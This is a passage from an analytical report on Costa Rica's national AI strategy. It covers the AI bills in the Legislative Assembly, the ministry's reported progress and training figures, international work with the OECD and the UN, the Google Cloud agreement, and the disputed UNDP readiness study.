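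In the strategy, MICITT does not name an AI chapter of the code and says only that the code will determine its own scope. This leaves open whom any rules on AI would bind. The clearest indication is the Digital Government Seal. MICITT explains in the 2023 edition that a high-level commission awards the seal to institutions that submit a project for review and comply with the code. The seal gives no one the power to inspect institutions that do not apply, and it offers no clear way to reach private developers. The action plan includes no commitment to write the four tiers into the code.

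### The bills in the Legislative Assembly

Deputies have introduced several bills on AI. The best known is no. 23.771 of 2023, Castro Mora's *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica*. Its sponsors state at the start that they developed it with ChatGPT-4, and they include the prompt, which told the program to think like a lawyer and legislative adviser and to use technical vocabulary. According to the OECD's entry, *Law on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica (23771)* (2026), the bill would create an AI regulator, ARIA, and require AI systems to be registered and supervised.

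By April 2024 the committee had reworded the bill, and the deputies asked the telecommunications regulator, SUTEL, for its views on the substitute text. SUTEL's *Informe de opinión desde la perspectiva de la competencia* (2024), an internal opinion on competition, went to its legal unit in May, and its *Criterio sobre el texto sustitutivo del proyecto de ley expediente N° 23771* (2024) went to the Assembly in July. On 12 September 2024, six weeks before the strategy appeared, a majority of the science, technology and education committee recommended the bill in its report, the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (2024). The committee was still receiving opinions on the bill in August 2025.

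The second bill, no. 23.919, dates from October 2023. It would both regulate AI and promote research and development, and it includes provisions on governance, risk management and human rights, according to the OECD's *Law for the Responsible Promotion of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica (23919)* (2026). It too had a substitute text by May 2025.

A third bill, no. 24.484, followed in August 2024. The technical report by the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica (2025) describes 18 articles meant to bring AI into public administration and give it a legal basis. The OECD's summary accompanying its entry on the *Código Nacional de Tecnologías Digitales* describes a broader bill that would also cover the private sector, require risk-based oversight, and ban subliminal manipulation and the unauthorised use of a person's data or likeness. On 23 October 2025 the committee adopted a new version,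 the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley para la Implementación de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial (IA)* (2025).

The introduction to bill 25.408, the *Ley para la Promoción de Tecnologías Digitales Emergentes para el Desarrollo* (Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica, 2026), also mentions AI, but the bill covers emerging digital technologies in general.

When the OECD last updated its entries on bills 23.771 and 23.919, on 17 May 2026, it still listed both as proposals. It is unconfirmed whether the Assembly has voted on any of the bills since then.

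### Arguments for and against a law

Much of the case for legislation rests on gaps in the strategy. A law could specify who classifies a system, bind companies as well as ministries, require incident reports and empower an authority to impose fines. The Assembly's technical report on bill 24.484 also argues for legislation on efficiency grounds, saying that systematic use of AI in government would improve services and make better use of resources, and that officials need legal cover for the new processes.

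The objections to an AI law are mostly about cost and capacity. In slides published by the University of Costa Rica, Rodríguez Maffioli (2025) warns of high compliance costs and the effect on small firms, start-ups and research. He also finds that AI bills in Latin America follow the European model closely and pay little attention to local needs and capacities. Effective supervisory authorities are lacking, so a law might raise expectations that the state cannot meet. This last objection is the strongest, because the action plan provides little for supervision, but it is more a reason to fund a regulator alongside a law than a reason not to have one.

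In August 2025, the governing council of the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica, a public university, opened its *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.771* (2025) with article 84 of the Constitution, which guarantees the independence of state universities. It had cited the same article that May in its *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.919* (2025). The article matters for bill 23.771 because a regulator that registers and supervises AI systems could end up supervising university research. Exempting universities altogether would also exempt the AI they use on students and applicants. A narrower exemption for research would protect academic work and keep admissions and grading covered by the law.

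In the strategy's passage on legal instruments, MICITT proposes executive decrees for areas such as public administration, education and health, along with technical standards and ethical guidelines. The decrees would serve as a guide for the private sector. In this passage, MICITT takes no position on the bills then before the Assembly and does not mention a separate AI regulator.

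## Reception and reported progress, October 2024 to December 2026

MICITT promised annual progress reports and an evaluation every two years. Counting from the strategy's publication, two reports and the first evaluation were due by late October 2026. None has been found. MICITT may have internal versions, but outsiders have no official count of how many action plan targets the institutions have met.

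The closest substitute is the ministry's yearly account of its own work, MICITT's *Memoria 2025-2026*. It has progress reports on five other plans, including the national science plan and the digital transformation strategy, but none on the ENIA. The ENIA appears as a single item of the digital transformation strategy, with a score of 83.33% and the label "partially fulfilled". The score does not measure progress on the ENIA's own targets, and because it covers 2023 to 2025, it probably reflects the writing and launch of the ENIA more than the work that followed.

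The ministry's figures on data governance are more informative because public AI projects depend on usable data. This area scored 32.33%, the lowest in the digital transformation strategy. Its model for governing public-sector data reached 23.08%, and its project to help local governments use big data was at 0%. MICITT says progress is hard to track because staff combine and check the figures by hand, institutions change their projects after the plan is set, and employees leave. An ENIA report would face the same difficulties.

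The other main source is *Informe Final de Gestión de la Dirección de Investigación, Desarrollo e Innovación* (Avalos Elizondo, 2026), a handover report by the official whom the strategy credits as its writer. It covers his time as director up to 30 April 2026. He credits the ENIA with more than a hundred actions in public bodies but does not list them. His directorate had a tool for tracking its goals under the ministry's operating plan, the science plan and the national development plan, but he does not say that it tracked the ENIA's targets.

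### Reception

There is little evidence of how business, universities and civil society received the strategy in late 2024. MICITT's case that it was well received relies mainly on international rankings. Avalos Elizondo cites Costa Rica's fifth place in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), ahead of Mexico and Argentina, and its recognition in the Government AI Readiness Index of Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. A good position in these rankings is weak evidence that the strategy is working, because they compare countries on many conditions, such as connectivity and talent, that existed before it. Oxford Insights has also long given governments credit simply for having a national AI strategy.

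Industry's use of AI has grown. El Financiero's *¿Está preparada Costa Rica para la IA?* reports that a recent Chamber of Industries survey found that most firms in the sector already use AI in their processes, with smaller firms behind large ones. The article does not attribute this to the ENIA.

The claim that Costa Rica was the first country in Central America with a national AI strategy predates the strategy. The Tico Times' *In Central America, Costa Rica Will Be the First Country to Implement* (2023) forecast this in March 2023, based on MICITT's plans, nineteen months before the strategy was published. The Dominican Republic, a Caribbean country that belongs to the Central American Integration System, launched a national AI strategy later in 2023, so Costa Rica was not first within that regional bloc. It may still have been first among the seven countries on the isthmus, but no comparison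 of them confirms this.

### Results and announcements in order of date

| Date | Item | Latest known status | Place in the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5G mobile service | Operating in all seven provinces | Target for 2025 |
| 2025 | National Digital Government Agency (ANGD) | Operating | Expected to lead public AI projects |
| 2025 | Management model for the regulatory sandbox | Under way in April 2026 | Target for 2025 |
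| 2025 | Framework for AI in clinical diagnosis | No published result known | Target for 2025 |
| From 2025 | OECD AI Policy Toolkit | Under way in April 2026 | Fits Axis 7, which has no set targets |
| 2026 | Classroom AI guides | Presented; number of teachers reached unclear | Related to teacher training |
| May 2026 | Regional dialogue on AI governance | Planned; outcome unconfirmed | Fits Axis 7 |
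| August 2026 | Agreement with Google Cloud | Signed, no projects named | Arose separately |
| November 2026 | AI assistant for government procedures | Announced for 2027 | Apparently arose separately |

The clearest result among the 2025 targets is 5G, although the ENIA contributed little to it. The state auctioned radio spectrum in January 2025, and the winners' concessions began that August. The three national operators, Claro, Liberty and ICE, announced their 5G plans in the second half of the year. MICITT now reports 5G services of various kinds in every province but does not break them down by operator, so it is uncertain whether all three met the deadline.

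Progress on the sandbox is harder to judge. MICITT's *Plan de Acción ENIA* (2025) required the ministry only to produce a management model that year. Work began with a workshop of more than 40 public, private and academic participants. Avalos Elizondo writes in one passage that the ministry has designed the sandbox, and in another that it has started to design it. He advises his successor that the project needs specialised technical leadership to reach its pilot phase, so no company was testing a system in the sandbox in April 2026. He also recommends a framework law for sandboxes in several sectors, because the project needs legal backing.

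No published version of the Health Ministry's framework for clinical diagnosis has been found either. The social security fund (CCSS) is working on AI to support diagnosis through its electronic health record, a project MICITT lists as in progress. Doctors could therefore receive the tool before they receive the rules. MICITT also scores the fund's predictive models at 100% under the digital transformation strategy, whereas the ENIA action plan set a 2025 target of 30% for the fund's predictive health model. These may be different projects, or one project with two sets of targets.

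ANGD began operating in 2025, with a management structure and active functions, but MICITT does not mention any AI projects or risk assessment work by the agency. The cybersecurity directorate has become a permanent unit with 21 staff. MICITT, the judicial investigation agency and the intelligence service have also acquired a forensic laboratory with foreign aid. The laboratory partly provides the forensic capacity promised in the strategy, though MICITT does not describe the equipment as AI-based.

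### Training and equipment

Avalos Elizondo reports that the ministry's programmes trained more than 5,000 people in AI. In his covering letter, this total includes an IDB course on generative AI and a course by UNESCO and Oxford's Saïd Business School. Elsewhere in the report, he lists the two courses separately, with about 2,000 and more than 1,500 people respectively. The IDB course was for public employees across Latin America and the Caribbean, and he does not say how many were Costa Rican. The total may therefore include people from other countries, and anyone who took more than one course could be counted twice.

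The training for companies is smaller and easier to count. DisruptIA, a programme on using AI in business decisions, worked with 15 businesses in 2024 and 27 in 2025, at an average cost of about ₡2.4 million each. Agroboost helped 87 farm businesses with precision agriculture and data use in 2025. MICITT and the training institute INA together reached 342 businesses between 2023 and 2025, but that figure includes courses on subjects such as tourism and cybersecurity. The ministry has a target of giving technical assistance to 200 small businesses and farms, and whether it has met that target depends on which programmes it counts.

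The number of community innovation laboratories (LINC) had grown to 26 by early 2026. According to MICITT, they trained 4,419 people in 2025 in skills such as robotics, 3D printing and flying drones. The ministry gives no separate figure for AI, so the total cannot be compared with the target of 600 people trained in AI skills. The new equipment promised for twelve laboratories is part of a ₡1,098 million project that also covers 44 community computer centres. Avalos Elizondo reports that little of the money has been spent because of operational problems at the Promotora, the state innovation agency.

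Computing power is still very limited. Avalos Elizondo puts the country's high-performance computing capacity at less than 0.01 petaflops, or ten trillion calculations per second, which a single modern data-centre chip can exceed. His directorate designed a programme, GEN I/O, that includes an AI computing cluster at the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica in Cartago, at a cost of ₡6,250 million. The programme goes well beyond the pre-feasibility study in the action plan, but it still depends on funding over several years.

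Two smaller items in the handover report suggest that the ministry's resources are limited. Although a gender perspective is one of the ENIA's principles, MICITT's entire gender equality committee resigned in 2025, citing a lack of money, expertise and formal standing, and had received no answer by April 2026. A commission on cultural rights also asked the ministry about AI and artists' intellectual property, but the procedure is on hold until the ENIA defines it.

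### Work with the OECD and the United Nations

The ministry's most visible international project is the OECD AI Policy Toolkit, which Costa Rica led through MICITT and its foreign trade ministry. The voluntary toolkit is meant to help governments, especially in emerging economies, put the OECD's AI principles into practice by assessing their readiness, finding gaps and choosing what to do first. Costa Rica presented it as a main product of the OECD ministerial meeting it chaired in June 2025, and foreign partners helped raise more than €500,000. By April 2026 the toolkit had been tested in workshops in Asia and Costa Rica, but Avalos Elizondo still described international validation as work to be continued.

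The toolkit represents some progress on Axis 7, on international leadership, and is a rare case of Costa Rica contributing to the international rules it adopts. Its value within Costa Rica is less certain, because MICITT had already identified the weaknesses there that it is meant to diagnose, such as poor data and limited public capacity. MICITT and the foreign trade ministry also trained 20 companies in the OECD's voluntary guidance on checking AI for harm, one of the few reported activities to bring the strategy's ideas on risk directly to businesses.

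In 2026 Costa Rica presented its AI policy to the UN's regional forum on sustainable development. The minister, Bogantes Zamora, and the UN's resident coordinator, Salazar, list results under the ENIA in their slides, *Gobernar la IA para acelerar el desarrollo sostenible*. The results include guides for schools called "Inteligencia Artificial en clase" ("AI in class"). The slides give figures of more than 64,000 teachers and about a million students for 2026, but do not make clear whether the teachers had already received the guides or were due to. Receiving a guide is also not the same as completing a course, so the figure cannot show whether the Education Ministry is on track to meet its target of training 45% of teachers that year.

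The slides also describe AI in use at the Finance Ministry, CCSS, the Labour Ministry and the export agency PROCOMER. Examples include a WhatsApp assistant for booking cervical screening appointments and models that help coffee and avocado growers detect pests. The slides include no figures on accuracy, use or savings for any of them.

Costa Rica and the UN also planned a Latin American and Caribbean dialogue on AI governance in San José in May 2026. It was meant to produce a shared regional position before the UN's global dialogue in Geneva, a declaration, and ways for governments to cooperate. It is unconfirmed whether the governments adopted the declaration.

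### Google and the assistant for government procedures

On 18 August 2026 MICITT signed an agreement with Google Cloud to apply AI in public services. La Nación's *Costa Rica y Google anuncian alianza para intensificar uso de inteligencia artificial* reports that President Laura Fernández mentioned education, health and security but named no specific projects. The minister added urban transport. The agreement fits the strategy's objective of improving public services, but it came a year after the latest known action plan and has no published indicator or target.

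The second, more concrete announcement is that MICITT is developing a "National Agent for Public Services" with the Center for Public Intelligence, with a gradual launch planned for the first half of 2027. People would ask it by text or voice how to complete a government procedure. Carlos Morales, the ministry's director of digital governance, said it would also guide them through the process step by step, as far as the platform's integrations allow (Umaña Rojas, 2026, *Micitt desarrolla un asistente con IA que le guiaría en trámites públicos*).

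For now the agreement gives the assistant no access to personal data or to institutions' systems. The assistant could explain how to renew a permit, for instance, but could not check or submit an application. That limits both its usefulness and the harm it could do. The main remaining danger is wrong advice. Institutions would supply the official information it relies on, so the quality of its answers would depend on how well they keep that information up to date. MICITT has no cost figure yet, and the agreement does not oblige it to contribute money. Umaña Rojas does not connect the project with the ENIA.

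### The AILA study

In August 2026, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and MICITT published the AI Landscape Assessment (AILA), the broadest assessment of Costa Rica's position since the strategy. It covers how ready the country is to adopt AI but does not check the ENIA's targets or budget, so it cannot replace the promised evaluation.

The method has three pillars: the conditions for developing and adopting AI, the public sector's capacity to use it, and regulation and ethics. The researchers combined documents, surveys and workshops with people from different sectors. The two surveys received 45 responses from stakeholders and 36 from experts.

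The study places Costa Rica at a "systematic" stage of readiness. According to *Evaluación de IA* (Murillo, 2026), this means the country has organised initiatives and real institutions to build on, but still lacks the operating capacity, coordination and safeguards to use AI safely on a large scale. El Financiero describes the challenge as a double transition, because the state has to finish its digital transformation while it begins to adopt AI.

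The researchers count the ENIA among Costa Rica's strengths, as evidence of a clear direction. They also list a fairly solid digital and institutional base, good connectivity by regional standards and some open data. They note, however, that Costa Rica has improved in the OECD's Digital Government Index but remains below the OECD average. El Financiero reports good basic AI literacy but a shortage of advanced applied skills and a loss of trained people to other countries.

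The gaps fall into four areas:

- **Data.** Workshop participants described systems that cannot exchange data, poor quality, too few common standards and no clear rules for storage and use.
- **Access.** Connectivity is weaker outside the Greater Metropolitan Area, and local regulations and other obstacles slow the building of networks.
- **Public capacity.** Institutions lack hardware, coordinate poorly and lose time to paperwork.
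- **Trust.** Applied regulation, up-to-date data protection, cybersecurity and supervision of AI all have holes.

Based on these gaps, the researchers recommend that Costa Rica improve the governance and quality of its data, extend digital infrastructure to underserved areas, turn the strategy into working public services, develop and retrain its workforce, and strengthen the rules for safe and responsible use. They think the main problem is execution and see no need for a new vision.

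### Two experts dispute the results

Two Costa Rican specialists challenged the study three days after the first press reports, in *Expertos cuestionan resultados de evaluación de Inteligencia Artificial* (Murillo, 2026). Tomás de Camino, who directs the School of Intelligent Systems at Universidad Cenfotec, objected to the method. By his count, 52 of the 81 survey answers, or 64.2%, came from people linked to the government. He considers the study a small survey of perceptions with a strong emphasis on governance, and "not very rigorous" if presented as a full assessment. He expected much more on research, companies, start-ups, investment and computing.

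His objection weakens the overall rating more than it weakens the list of gaps. Officials have some reason to view their own institutions favourably, so their complaints about data and coordination are fairly credible. MICITT's own low score for data governance is consistent with these complaints. A sample like this cannot establish how AI is developing in companies and laboratories, because most of the respondents do not work there.

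Jaime Figueres, president of the Fundación Costarricense de IA Responsable (Costa Rican Foundation for Responsible AI), rejected the central conclusion. He argued that a country can have a strategy and institutions without the strategy being adequate or the institutions mature. If Costa Rica has serious problems with data, talent, computing, public capacity and cybersecurity, he said, the strategy may need a thorough revision and not just better execution. He also saw a circle of self-validation and doubted that UNDP was the right organisation to evaluate this technology.

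The circularity is at least partly real, because MICITT wrote the strategy and co-published a study that counts it as a strength. The action plan also supports Figueres's main argument, since executing it better would not give the country much computing power or supply missing targets or a budget. But on data governance, the plan has targets and the institutions are behind, which fits AILA's diagnosis better. Murillo's article contains no reply from MICITT or UNDP.

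### The change of government in May 2026

Paula Bogantes, who led MICITT when it published the ENIA, was still minister in August 2026 under President Fernández's new government. The technical leadership changed when Avalos Elizondo left on 7 May. His handover form lists "N/A" for a successor and for a meeting with one. He warned that losing people who knew the ENIA and the OECD work was one of the most critical risks for the directorate, because Costa Rican science policy had long depended more on individuals than on systems.

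A reorganisation in September 2024, a month before the strategy came out, had merged several units, and he wrote that his enlarged team was still learning its new work. He asked the ministry to create specialist posts in AI governance. It is unconfirmed whether the new government has done so or who now coordinates the ENIA.

No decision to revise or replace the strategy is known. AILA, a study the new government's MICITT published with UNDP in August, treats the ENIA as the country's current direction, so the ministry appears to have kept the strategy. In its own announcements since May, the ministry has favoured partnerships to bring AI into public services, which is also an aim of the strategy.

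There is no sign of a dedicated budget for the ENIA. MICITT acknowledged before the handover that salaries and transfers leave little room for new initiatives. Some outside money is coming through the IDB's grant-funded project *Building an adequate ecosystem for AI development and deployment in Costa Rica* (2026), which had reached its implementation phase by November. Its connection with the ENIA is unconfirmed. National spending on research and development was 0.29% of GDP in 2024, down from the 0.37% given in the strategy's draft. Avalos Elizondo proposed raising it to between 0.8% and 1% by 2032 as part of the next national science plan.
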